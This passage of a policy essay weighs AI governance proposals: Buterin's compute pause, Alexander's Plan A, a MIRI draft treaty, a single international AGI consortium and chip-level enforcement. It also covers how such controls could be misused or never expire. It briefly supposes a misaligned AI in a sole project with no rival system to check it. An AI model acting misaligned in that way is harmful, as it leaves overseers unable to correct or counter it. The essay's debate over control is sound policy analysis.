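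A limit that lasts four or five years is still useful if people use the time well, for example by securing laboratories, replacing old software or learning to tell whether an AI is safe. Buterin proposes his pause as a stopgap while defences catch up. If everyone treated it as a permanent solution and did nothing else, they would face the same danger afterwards, when computers would be much cheaper.

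### Powers that outlast their purpose

Alexander thinks people greatly exaggerate how much chip rules would restrict freedom. He compares them to the American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register, keep records and admit inspectors. Doctors find these rules maddening, but they haven't led to dictatorship. He estimates that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulated American industries. He adds that the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to check who their customers are in January 2026, and that he knows of no critic of Plan A who complained.

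The comparison is fair for factories, and there are far fewer chip factories than drug factories. But the harm from a rule often comes from what officials do with it later. In the early 1970s the US government began requiring banks to report cash transactions over $10,000. Fifty years later prices had risen about sevenfold but the threshold hadn't changed, so the rule covered far more ordinary customers without anyone voting to extend it. A chip limit would expand in the same way if computers improved and the limit didn't change. Officials also used an export control directive to take Fable 5 away from Americans in June.

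Nuclear inspections are a better precedent for optimists. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and its inspectors have kept to nuclear materials for more than half a century. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. The treaty also lets the five countries that already had bombs keep them, and an accelerationist would expect an AI treaty to favor its two founders in the same way.

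Hardware checks are particularly vulnerable to government misuse. Petrie and Aarne call their guarantees flexible because the rules can be changed after the chip is sold, which is necessary when AI methods change. The same feature would let a government replace "count the operations" with "refuse to train models that criticize the president". Bostrom suggested the usual remedy of building the system so that several independent parties must agree before it does anything. Publishing the designs would also help, since outsiders could check what the chip enforces.

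An expiry date on Buterin's lock would probably help most. The machines stop if the three bodies stop signing, which gives those bodies a permanent role in the world economy. If the lock instead opened permanently after ten years by default, anyone who wanted to keep that power would have to persuade legislatures to renew it.

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after years of success in AI alignment, but add that leaders might first want to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. A council that wanted to keep its authority could always point to one of those problems as unsolved, so Verdon's complaint about the extra decimal place of safety applies here.

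### Whether one international project would be the monopoly

Some proposals would create the centralized control Verdon fears. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would similarly have given an international authority control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

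A single project would remove the race between companies and the pressure it creates to skip safety tests. It would also give the project's managers the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about in their study of coups. If the project's AI were misaligned, there would be no similar system to compare it with or to oppose it. Citizens of a member state could not vote out the consortium, though they could vote out their own government.

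The MIRI draft's ban, by contrast, also binds the United States and China. Nobody would have a stronger AI than everyone else, so the two governments would decide what AI development is allowed but wouldn't have a monopoly on the technology. Scher and colleagues reply to the charge of authoritarianism that without an agreement, superintelligence would probably leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is strong if one laboratory gets far ahead but weak if several stay close, and they don't show which will happen. Their draft might also eventually lead to a monopoly, because one of the conditions they suggest for lifting the ban is "a globally-monitored AI development project".

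Plan A is designed to avoid a monopoly. Companies would keep competing below a shared ceiling and would have to publish their research methods, so that others with enough chips could catch up. The plan projects that by 2035 there would be about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Verdon's own standard is the size of the gap between the leader and everyone else, and by that standard this could be better than the present. Accelerationists rarely give the plan credit for this.

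The difficulty is getting governments to adopt the whole plan. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could ban open weights and skip the rule about publishing methods. A commenter on the critical essay argued more broadly that any plan to limit AI and spread power has a close variant that limits AI but leaves power with whoever carries it out, and that those people would do better under the variant. Publishing methods is also easier to abandon than a chip register, since a company can just stop.

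The order in which governments adopted the parts would therefore matter. A government that required open methods and outside access to the best models before it got a register or a switch would be giving something up first. The moves so far have been much smaller. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, then recommended using existing talks with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Research on verification doesn't give anyone the power to stop a training run, and it would show whether inspectors can check a rival's data centre without reading what is in it.
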